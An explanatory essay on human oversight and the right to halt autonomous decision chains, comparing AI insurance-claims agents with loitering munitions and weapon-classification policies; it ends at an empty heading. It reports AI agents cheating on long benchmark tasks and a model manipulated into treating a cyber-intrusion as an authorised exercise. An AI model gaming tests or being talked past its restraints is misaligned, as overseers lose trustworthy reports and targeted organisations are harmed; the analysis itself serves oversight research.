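# Human control and the right to halt autonomous AI decision chains in civilian and military use

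## What is an autonomous decision chain, and what does it mean to have a right to halt it?

An autonomous decision chain is a sequence of decisions that a computer system makes and acts on by itself, with each step changing the situation for the next. Insurers use such chains to settle small claims, and armed forces use them in weapons that search for, choose and attack targets. Lawmakers and diplomats mostly deal with civilian and military uses separately. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk, while states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Participants in both debates repeatedly ask whether a person can still stop the machine once it is running, and who that person should be.

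### Point decisions and decision chains

Much of what people call AI involves no decision chain. It makes point decisions instead. A point decision is a single output, such as a score, a refusal or a target recommendation, after which the system does nothing more until a person or another process acts. For example, an insurer's program might read a claim and estimate an 80 per cent likelihood that it is genuine. A claims handler then looks at the score and pays or refuses the claim.

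In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to process claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven software agents. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent handles data security. Four others check whether the policy covers the loss, match the claim to a weather event, screen for fraud and calculate the amount. An audit agent then writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The steps before the employee's review take less than five minutes in total.

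The employee's decision is a checkpoint, a point in the chain where the system must wait for review or approval before continuing. Without it, the claims agent would investigate, decide and pay on its own. Allianz already runs something close to this in German pet insurance. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7 per cent of claims in 2025 were processed fully automatically. When the system is uncertain, it passes the claim to a person. Both accounts are the company's own publicity, and neither gives an error rate for the automated checks. The missing figure matters more for a chain than for a single score, because a mistake about the storm carries through to the fraud check and the payout.

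The military version of the scoring program is a decision support system, software that recommends a decision and leaves the action to a person. It might flag a building as a likely command post, and an officer then decides whether to order a strike. The military version of the claims agent is a loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Palladyne AI, which sells the Israeli-made Harop, advertises that the weapon can fly for nine hours, during which it can search an area, locate and identify targets, plan a route and strike.

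A munition that does all this without further human intervention after someone activates it is an autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon adopted a definition in nearly these words in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. International forums have still not agreed on a definition, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026).

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare how errors lead to harm in the two kinds of military system. If a decision support system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, harm follows only when somebody believes the output and acts on it. An autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks unless something prevents it. Similarly, in insurance, a claims handler can block a bad score by doing nothing, whereas an autonomous claims agent keeps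 paying until somebody intervenes. Requiring a person to act on the output offers real protection, but that protection can be weak. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn the person into a passive approver.

People still make decisions about a chain, but earlier and in general terms. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so its user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Similarly, an insurer that sets the rules for an AI claims agent decides what sort of claim gets paid and finds out later which claims were.

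Software doesn't have to be sophisticated to be part of a decision chain. Even the crude scoring program becomes part of one if it is connected to the bank so that every score above 80 triggers a transfer. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that detects and selects targets. In manual mode the operator decides whether to engage a selected target, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. How much a chain includes is also debatable. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating a whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

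### In, on and out of the loop

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the usual terms for the human role to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Writers later added a middle position, "on the loop", and Human Rights Watch applied all three to weapons in 2012. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, it acts with no person able to approve or intervene at the time.

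DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using these terms, partly because a person's position depends on how one defines the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and deciding to switch on the cruise control, but is on the loop, watching, if it covers only the control of speed and distance.

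Some of the confusion goes away if the label attaches to one step and not to a whole system. DiNapoli himself allows that loops may be useful for describing isolated, well-defined decision cycles, and a single step in a chain is about as well defined as a cycle gets. In Allianz's account of Nemo, nobody approves the weather match before the chain moves on, so people are out of the loop at that step. They are in the loop at the payment. In German pet insurance the position changes from one claim to the next, and the system's own uncertainty determines which claims a person sees. (Any scheme that gives a whole system one autonomy level, a rank for how much it does without a person, has to flatten this variation somehow.)

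The operator's position relative to the loop can also change with the Harop drone. The Indian defence magazine FORCE describes a fully autonomous mode, in which the drone homes in on radar emissions, and a human-in-the-loop mode. In a supervised flight, an operator might be on the loop while the drone searches and in the loop when it strikes. In the autonomous mode, without a working link to an operator, nobody is in or on the loop.

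When a seller or an army describes a weapon as having a human in the loop, it helps to ask at which step. An article from Brookings cites the military analyst Paul Scharre, who defines loitering munitions as weapons that search, decide and engage with no human able to intervene. A 2023 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross reports that most manufacturers claim the opposite, that an operator must authorise the release of force, and concludes that militaries did not then appear to be using the munitions as autonomous weapons. The post also recounts the dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2, which a UN panel of experts appeared to describe as having attacked militias in Libya in March 2020 without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the weapon's missions, though it had earlier advertised the Kargu-2 in very different terms.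 Claims about what a weapon can do are easily confused with claims about how soldiers used it on a given day, which outsiders can rarely check.

Official wording can also be ambiguous. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that describes human-in-the-loop systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". Read literally, that includes an operator who launches a munition and walks away. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli cites, says a person who only gives the initial order is out of the loop.

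### Authority, means and opportunity

"Halt right" describes a person's or body's recognised authority to stop a system or suspend its use. It is not a general legal term. Laws and policies instead use terms such as oversight (the AI Act's word), intervention, suspension, deactivation or, in the law of war, cancelling an attack. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways, according to AGORA's database entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. These terms differ in meaning, and a duty to oversee a system does not by itself establish who may switch it off.

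A person with the authority to halt a decision chain also needs the means, which is a mechanism that works, and the opportunity, which is enough time and information to use it. Researchers on oversight describe similar requirements but divide them somewhat differently. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate an overseer's capability, which includes authority and skill, from whether the intervention is feasible in the situation. Boulanin and colleagues observe that an autonomous weapon removes its user's discretion not to shoot, unless a direct supervisor has both the time and a mechanism to override it.

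A person can easily have one of the three parts without the others. A claims manager may have written authority to halt the claims agent but no means of doing so, because the software offers no way to hold a payment. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such things "pseudo-options". Its examples are a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An engineer at the software supplier may be able to cut the agent's access to the bank in a minute but have no authority to decide which claims an insurer pays.

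Opportunity is harder to see from outside, because organisation charts and technical manuals don't record it. An operator may have the authority to abort a strike and a working abort command, but get a clear picture of the target only two seconds before impact. Or she may have plenty of time but a picture too blurred to tell a radar truck from a bus. Gaube and colleagues point out more generally that the delay between a warning sign and the failure limits what an overseer can do. Opportunity also depends on where the information comes from. Nemo's final reviewer works from a summary that one of the agents wrote, so she may never see an error that the audit agent misses unless she goes back to the claim itself.

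Sterz and colleagues would add two conditions about the person. The overseer needs self-control, including the ability to stay attentive through a dull shift, and must want to reduce the risk. These conditions affect whether someone who holds all three parts of the right will use it to halt the chain.

### Four acts of halting

"Stopping the system" can mean four different acts, and each looks different for a claims agent and for a loitering munition.

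| Act | Claims agent | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding approval | A handler does not approve a proposed payment | An operator does not authorise the strike |
| Interrupting a run | A supervisor halts the agent partway through a batch of claims | An operator aborts an attack already under way |
| Taking a system out of use | The insurer suspends the agent for all claims | A commander withdraws the weapon from an operation |
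| Reversing an effect | The insurer recovers a wrong payment, or pays a claim it wrongly refused | Impossible for a death; at most repair or compensation |

Withholding approval is the easiest of these, because the system is already waiting, but it is possible only where somebody has built a checkpoint. Interrupting a run requires someone to notice a problem while the chain is running. Taking a system out of use protects people whom later runs would have affected but does little for those already harmed. Different people often hold these powers. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects a single AI-generated report, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions. If a rule gives somebody the power to "stop" an AI system without specifying which act, it could mean either the radiologist's power or the clinical lead's.

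An interruption has to come before the point of no return, after which stopping the system no longer prevents the harm. For a wrong payment, that point is roughly the transfer, because afterwards the insurer can only try to get the money back. For a munition, it comes somewhere in the final dive. Popular Science's *Watch This Drone Turn Into A Missile* uses the phrase for the moment when the Harop stops being a drone and becomes a missile. Before then, a human watching its progress can call off the attack. A chain can have several such points because it can do several kinds of harm. The insurer can correct a wrongful refusal weeks later without much damage if the claimant has savings, but perhaps not if she needed the money for food that evening.

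Even a timely interruption may go badly if the system has no safe state, meaning a condition in which it causes no further harm once stopped. FORCE describes the Harop as flying back to base and landing if it has not engaged a target, which is close to a safe state. Boulanin and colleagues report that some autonomous weapons have fail-safe mechanisms that make them deactivate, cancel the mission or self-destruct in situations their programming does not allow for. Self-destruction may be safe over open sea but not over a town.

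Halting an autonomous decision chain is not always safe. If an insurer halts an AI claims agent during a flood, it prevents wrong payments but also delays correct ones, and people with flood damage wait until human handlers take over the queue. If an operator shuts down a Patriot battery for fear of hitting a friendly aircraft, the battery also stops defending the people below against incoming missiles.

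## Why is a chain of decisions harder to oversee than a single decision?

A claims handler who reviews a single score has one output to judge, and nothing happens until she has judged it. A chain is harder to oversee for four reasons. Errors accumulate over the steps. An early error changes the information that later steps use. Steps that look harmless individually can add up to something harmful. The system may also act faster than anyone can review its actions.

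### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a job, with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.99 to the power of 50, or 60.5 per cent, so the agent makes at least one error in about two runs out of five. At 100 steps, only 36.6 per cent of runs are free of error. To get 95 per cent of 50-step runs right, the designers would have to cut the error rate per step to about one in a thousand.

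They could add checkpoints instead. Suppose reviewers check the work after every ten steps, and find and fully repair 80 per cent of the segments that contain a fault. A fault occurs in 9.6 per cent of ten-step segments, and reviewers miss one in five of those, or 1.9 per cent of all segments. Over five segments, about 9 per cent of runs still end with an unrepaired fault, down from 39.5 per cent. This estimate assumes that reviewers never introduce mistakes and are as effective at the fifth checkpoint as at the first. Real reviewers may also catch much less than 80 per cent of faulty segments.

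In this calculation, a single review at step 50 does slightly better. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of faulty runs, 7.9 per cent of all runs end with a fault. Earlier reviews are useful because they can catch errors before an action that cannot be undone. Suppose the agent makes an irreversible money transfer at step 35, and any earlier error makes the payment wrong. With only a final review, about 30 per cent of runs make a wrong payment before anyone checks. With a review every ten steps, about 10 per cent do, partly because nobody has yet checked steps 31 to 35. Moving the third review from step 30 to step 35, just before the transfer, cuts the figure to about 6.5 per cent. The reviews at steps 40 and 50 come too late to prevent a wrong payment, however good the reviewers are.

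The weakest assumption here is that errors are independent. If they all came from a faulty storm feed that spoiled every step of one run in a hundred, each step would still go wrong 1 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent of runs would be clean. The other runs would be wrong from beginning to end, and reviewers who relied on the same feed would approve them at all five checkpoints. Shared information also limits the benefit of extra reviewers. A second reviewer at each checkpoint, also catching 80 per cent of faults, would cut the share of runs with a surviving fault from about 9 to about 2 per cent if the two missed faults independently, but would add nothing if both read the same misleading summary.

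### Reliability over longer tasks

In practice, AI agents become less reliable as their tasks get longer. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI agents can do unaided. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

METR expresses reliability as a time horizon. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to do it. They then run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve predicts those chances of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's page, lists both horizons from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026. The ratios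 in the last column are calculated from these figures.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8 hours) | 54 minutes (24–109 minutes) | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6 hours) | 90 minutes (52–159 minutes) | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6 hours) | 70 minutes (27–170 minutes) | 10.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1 hours) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7 hours) | 5.6 |

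Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert a long working day, and four times in five on those that would take little more than an hour.

The ratios also offer a rough check on the independence assumption. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, like the constant 1 per cent per step, its 50 per cent horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80 per cent horizon. All six models that Metavert lists have a larger ratio, though the intervals are too wide to rely much on any one of them. The ratios are probably larger because some tasks are beyond a given agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If failures cluster like this, running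 the agent again and comparing the answers is a poor check, because it may well fail the same way twice.

METR cautions that a horizon measures how hard a task is, in human time, not how long an agent can safely run alone. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that a program can score. Real jobs are messier, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, including the one for Mythos. When METR (2026) released the current set of tests, people had completed and timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates.

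According to Metavert, METR reviewed the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. For another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50 per cent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither figure. An overseer who checks only whether the final output passes a test would have accepted the illegitimate runs.

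There is no measured 99 per cent horizon, although that is closer to what most people would want from a system that pays money or fires weapons. METR explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. If the failure rate were constant, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 would be roughly three to ten minutes, depending on which of its two measured horizons is used. This is a guess, since the constant-rate assumption already fits the data badly, but it gives an idea of the scale.

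Newer results suggest that AI models can complete longer tasks but still have the same weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, presents tests of publicly available models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that the models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

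In everyday work the horizons look much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. Longer tasks failed more often, but the kind of work mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such company data that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

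Better agents don't necessarily make oversight easier, because people give them longer jobs. An insurer that trusted last year's agent with ten steps may trust a newer one with 50. It may then have about as many faulty runs as before, with more steps to search for the cause of each.

### Early errors become later inputs

A wrong score for one customer usually doesn't affect the next customer's file, but in a chain, later steps start from what earlier ones produced. In the 50-step example, when a run goes wrong, the first error comes on average at about step 23, which leaves about 27 steps to build on it. The 60.5 per cent figure for clean runs still holds if 1 per cent is the chance of error at a step when every earlier step has gone right, but the faulty runs get worse. One misread postcode may lead to a wrong weather match, a false suspicion of fraud and a refusal, and each of these later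 steps may be reasonable given what came before it.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in agents' time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an agent notices that a command failed and tries another, the error doesn't matter. To do this, though, the agent needs some sign that something went wrong. Software often provides one, such as a crash or a failed test, but an agent that misidentifies a building on a map gets no such sign.

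The military case is worse in one respect, because the early steps also decide where the system looks next. In a hypothetical example, a data fusion agent, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture, counts one truck seen by two drones as two trucks. A second agent interprets the pair as part of a convoy and recommends watching the road. The drones then send back more images of that road, which give the first agent more vehicles to count. By the time an officer sees a proposed target, the file contains plenty of supporting evidence, much of which was collected only because of the first mistake.

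Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents built on large language models for data fusion, intelligence analysis and battle management take over initiative and interpretation, and that the resulting risk to human judgement may be impossible to mitigate. Her argument concerns where judgement happens and doesn't measure how often errors spread. But it explains why an officer's final approval can be a weaker check than it appears, since he may judge the file correctly and still be wrong about the truck it describes.

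*Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) goes further and says that asking a person to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late in the process. This seems to conflict with the payment example, where the most useful checkpoint came immediately before the transfer. But a reviewer can catch 80 per cent of faults just before an irreversible step only if she can still see how the case came about. If she has only a finished summary and a few seconds, she may catch almost none, and a review of the raw sensor reports 20 steps earlier would do more good.

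### Harmless steps, harmful sequence

A chain can also do harm even when every step is permissible on its own. Suppose an AI claims agent changes the email address on a customer's account, then the bank details, and then reopens an old claim and pays it. Customers ask for each of these things every day, but a thief who had taken over the account would ask for all of them.

Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, makes this a main point of a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. He argues that autonomous operations break down into small actions such as moving, scanning and opening something, and that checking each one in isolation does not show where they lead. The article opens with a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Oktenli uses it to show that an adversary can get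 a model to drop its own restraint, but it also illustrates the problem of checking actions in isolation. Attackers linked to a state got a model to treat the operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations, from scouting networks to collecting passwords, and people stepped in at only a handful of points. Professional security testers do much the same things for clients who have hired them, so whether a step was permissible depended on who was asking and what came next, which could not be determined from the step alone.

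Checking how the steps in a chain combine takes much more work than checking each step alone. A reviewer can check 50 steps one at a time, but looking for harmful combinations among every pair would take 1,225 checks, and a harmful combination may involve more than two steps. In practice, designers choose a few things to track across the whole run, such as how much money has gone to accounts whose details changed that week. These rules catch the combinations that someone anticipated. CSIS's proposal to treat a whole kill chain as one weapon system partly responds to the same problem, since a reviewer who examines only the munition has no reason to ask what the targeting software did earlier.

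### When action outruns review

Even an overseer who recognises the problem has to act in time. A halt prevents the harm only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time to the point of no return*

with every time counted from the moment the chain goes wrong. Suppose a supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice that a claims agent is paying the wrong people and 30 to decide to stop it, and the software needs another 10 to halt. The total delay is 100 seconds. If the agent acts every two seconds, it takes 50 more actions in that time. If each action is a payment of up to 500 dollars, the insurer may have as much as 25,000 dollars to recover. And if the serious harm comes with the tenth action, 20 seconds in, the supervisor is 80 seconds late. Doing her part twice as fast wouldn't save her.

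The time it takes to notice an error is usually the hardest part to shorten, and it may grow as unreviewed work accumulates. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, and a reviewer can check work in a third of the time it would take her to do it, then every hour the agent produces five hours' worth of human work and she reviews three. After an eight-hour shift, 16 hours' worth of work is still unreviewed. An error made late in the day waits until the next day, even if she would spot it within a minute of opening the file.

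Military planners want speed, which shortens the time people have to intervene. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, reports that in Ukraine cheap drones and AI target identification have cut the time from detecting a target to shooting at it from days to minutes. A few minutes may still be enough to stop one strike, but they are less likely to be enough when the same people supervise dozens.

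Oktenli argues from this delay that when a system acts by default and a person merely supervises, nobody has really authorised the actions that are over before the supervisor can step in, and the commander has to answer for the result of a decision she never made. That overstates things a little, because a commander who activates a weapon for one hour over one stretch of sea has made a decision in the general way that Boulanin and colleagues describe, and that decision authorises the attacks that follow within those limits. Oktenli's argument does hold for whatever she didn't foresee when she set the limits. Supervision was supposed to cover those cases, and it can't if the action is over before anyone can intervene.

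### Should missing authorisation stop the system?

Oktenli proposes building the commander's authority into the machinery rather than slowing everything down to human speed, which would give the advantage to an adversary who refused to do the same. A mechanism outside the AI model, ideally anchored in hardware that the model doesn't control, would check whether each action is authorised, so that nobody could get past the limits by persuading the model to ignore them. Before a high-stakes action, the system would have to wait for a fixed period and abort if authorisation didn't arrive in that time. How much it could do alone would depend on the stakes. It might reposition itself or gather more sensor data freely, but would need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

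The abort rule deals directly with slow review. Under Oktenli's rule, a late supervisor delays or prevents the action, whereas a late on-the-loop supervisor fails to stop it. The third measure is less convincing as an answer to harmless-looking sequences, because it leaves the system free to take low-stakes steps, which are the ones that combine. A strike at the end of the sequence would still trigger a request for approval, but a network intrusion might never reach a step that looks serious enough to trigger one.

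The rule also depends on inaction being the safer mistake. It usually is when a loitering munition is hunting a truck near a hospital, because the commander can look for the truck again tomorrow. In air defence, inaction can be the worse mistake. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Suppose such a gun needed an operator's approval to fire, and an attack drone appeared one kilometre away, flying at 40 metres a second. It would arrive in 25 seconds. If the operator took 30 seconds to respond, the gun would abort and the drone would hit whatever the gun was protecting. The same would happen if the enemy jammed her link, so an enemy who knew about the rule would have a good reason to do that.

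In such a case, inaction also has a point of no return, because authorisation has to arrive and the shot has to take effect before the drone arrives. Oktenli's article doesn't discuss this situation, but his idea of tying autonomy to the stakes suggests a way to handle it. A commander could decide in advance, while she has time to think, to authorise the gun to fire at small uncrewed drones inside a defined area and to require approval for anything that might have people on board.

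In some cases, though, both mistakes can kill, as with the Patriot crew who suspect that the incoming missile on their screen is a friendly aircraft. Neither firing nor aborting is a safe default, so the choice depends on how likely and how bad each mistake would be. Advance permission also has a weakness, because it relies on the system classifying the target correctly. If the system mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, it removes the requirement for human approval when approval matters most. Oktenli wants a system to hand over to a person when trust in its inputs drops. That would help when the inputs are blurred or contradictory, but not when they are clear but wrong.

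## How do policies classify autonomy, and what depends on the class?

Oktenli's idea of giving a system more freedom when the stakes are low requires a way to judge how much freedom it has. Engineers have built scales for this since the 1970s, and governments now attach permits, approvals and legal responsibility to some of the classes. But the schemes measure different things, so a claims agent or a loitering munition can rank high on one and fall outside another.

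### From ten levels to four functions

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known early scale in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Each of its ten levels describes how a person and a computer share a single decision. The table paraphrases a 2000 restatement of the levels by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, using an insurance claim as the example.

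| Level | What the computer does | A claims agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The handler does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists pay, part-pay, refuse and investigate |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shortlists pay and investigate |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends paying 300 dollars |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Pays once the handler agrees |
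| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | Pays in an hour unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Pays and keeps a record she can look up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Pays and reports only what it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Pays, whatever she says |

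The operator is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7, the operator learns of an action only afterwards, if at all. A Harop that needs authorisation to strike is at level 5, one that attacks unless the operator aborts is at level 6, and one that attacks with no link to any person is at level 7 or above.

Level 6 covers very different situations. In the 1978 version, the computer informed the person in plenty of time to stop it, whereas the 2000 version allows the person a restricted time. That could be an hour or two seconds, and two seconds leaves an operator hardly any opportunity to abort. The scale also fits a chain of decisions badly because it describes only one. At level 7, an agent that pays a claim informs the supervisor afterward, which is too late to stop that payment but may be in time to stop the next one.

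The crude scoring program doesn't fit any of the ten levels well, because it doesn't suggest an action. The 2000 revision handles such cases by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The scoring program rates high for analysis and low for the rest. Project Nemo rates high for gathering and analysis and around the middle for choice, because the agents calculate an amount and an employee decides whether to pay it.

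Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to choose a level of automation for each function by considering first how it would affect people's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. A rating on either scale has no legal effect, but the idea of ranking systems by what is left for the person to do carried over into later schemes that do have legal effect.

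### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may warn her or brake briefly in an emergency. Level 1 software controls either steering or speed, so the adaptive cruise control in DiNapoli's example is level 1. Level 2 software controls both, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At level 3 the software does all the driving in the conditions its makers built it for, and the person may look away as long as she can take over when the car alerts her. At level 4 she no longer has to be ready to take over, and at level 5 the car can drive anywhere a person could.

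The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most in law, because the software takes over the job of watching the road from the person. California requires a permit to test vehicles at levels 3 to 5 on public roads, but not at level 2. In letters that became public in 2021, Tesla told the state's regulator that the software it sold as "Full Self-Driving" was level 2, which exempted it from the permit requirement.

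Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar distinction for liability without using SAE's numbers. The test is whether a car can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. When the government has authorised such a car and the system is in control, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and a company is responsible instead.

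SAE assigns a level to each driving feature rather than to the whole vehicle, so the same car can operate at level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at level 1 on a residential street. This is similar to labelling each step of an AI decision chain separately.

### The Pentagon's weapon classes

The US military classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if, once activated, it is meant to attack only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, and it is operator-supervised if operators can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. This last definition comes close to including a right to halt, since it covers both the means to stop the weapon and the time to do so.

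A weapon's class determines whether three senior officials must give extra approval before development and again before fielding. The table applies the rules to the weapons from the first section, as if American forces were proposing those weapons today.

| Class | Example | Extra senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A munition that attacks only the radar truck an operator has selected | Not needed if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
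| Operator-supervised autonomous | A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, with a crew able to stop it | Not needed for certain defensive uses against equipment |
| Autonomous, without supervision | A Harop that hunts for radars with no link to an operator | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment |

The boundary between the first two rows depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, an operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting a target. A munition is therefore semi-autonomous when sent to attack one particular radar truck and autonomous when sent to attack any radar of that type. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) regards this as the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. He led the working group that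 drafted the original directive in 2012.

Sometimes the class depends more on how crews use a weapon than on its hardware. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely only the selected target will be in view when the seeker switches on. If they fired it into an area where they only hoped to find a target, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon.

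Approval also depends on the target. Suppose the Marine Corps let Bullfrog, its anti-drone gun, choose and shoot at drones attacking a crewed base while an operator supervised. The gun would be an autonomous weapon but wouldn't need the extra approval, because the directive exempts such supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks. If it also selected people as targets, it would be no more autonomous but would need approval, because the exemption covers only equipment. However, Scharre gives aircraft and vehicles as examples of equipment, and those may have people inside.

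The 2023 revision widened this exemption. Previously, Scharre explains, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The exemption now also covers weapons that operators supervise over a network and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The label "operator-supervised" applies whether the supervisor is distant or standing beside the weapon, and both may have the same authority, but the distant supervisor needs a working network link to stop it.

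The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools or anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore assigns no class to the data fusion agent that counted one truck twice, even if that mistake determines which truck the weapon attacks.

### China's unstoppable weapons

The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons is the most common one, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. China has proposed a much narrower one. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

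- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

In the same paper, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they remain under human control, can be suspended by people at any time, and comply with the law of war.

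The ability to stop a weapon matters more under the Chinese definition than in the American scheme, where a weapon that operators can override is still an autonomous weapon system. Under the Chinese definition, a working stop command keeps a weapon out of the unacceptable class, however freely it chooses its targets. Lacking any of the other four features also keeps it out, because the definition requires all five.

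An ordinary landmine is lethal, acts without human control, usually can't be switched off and kills whoever steps on it, but it falls outside the unacceptable class because it doesn't learn. A Harop flying in autonomous mode without a link also falls outside that class, because it homes in on radars rather than attacking regardless of target. Neither weapon fits the acceptable class, which requires that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time. The proposal doesn't cover weapons that fall between the two classes, including some that people worry about most.

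A weapon with all five features would be nearly useless to the army that owned it, because the army could neither predict nor recall it. China could argue that military powers might therefore sign a ban this narrow, but the ban would change little. The definition also doesn't specify the circumstances in which a weapon must be impossible to stop. A drone with an abort command can be terminated on the test range but not when an enemy jams its link.

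### User roles for AI agents

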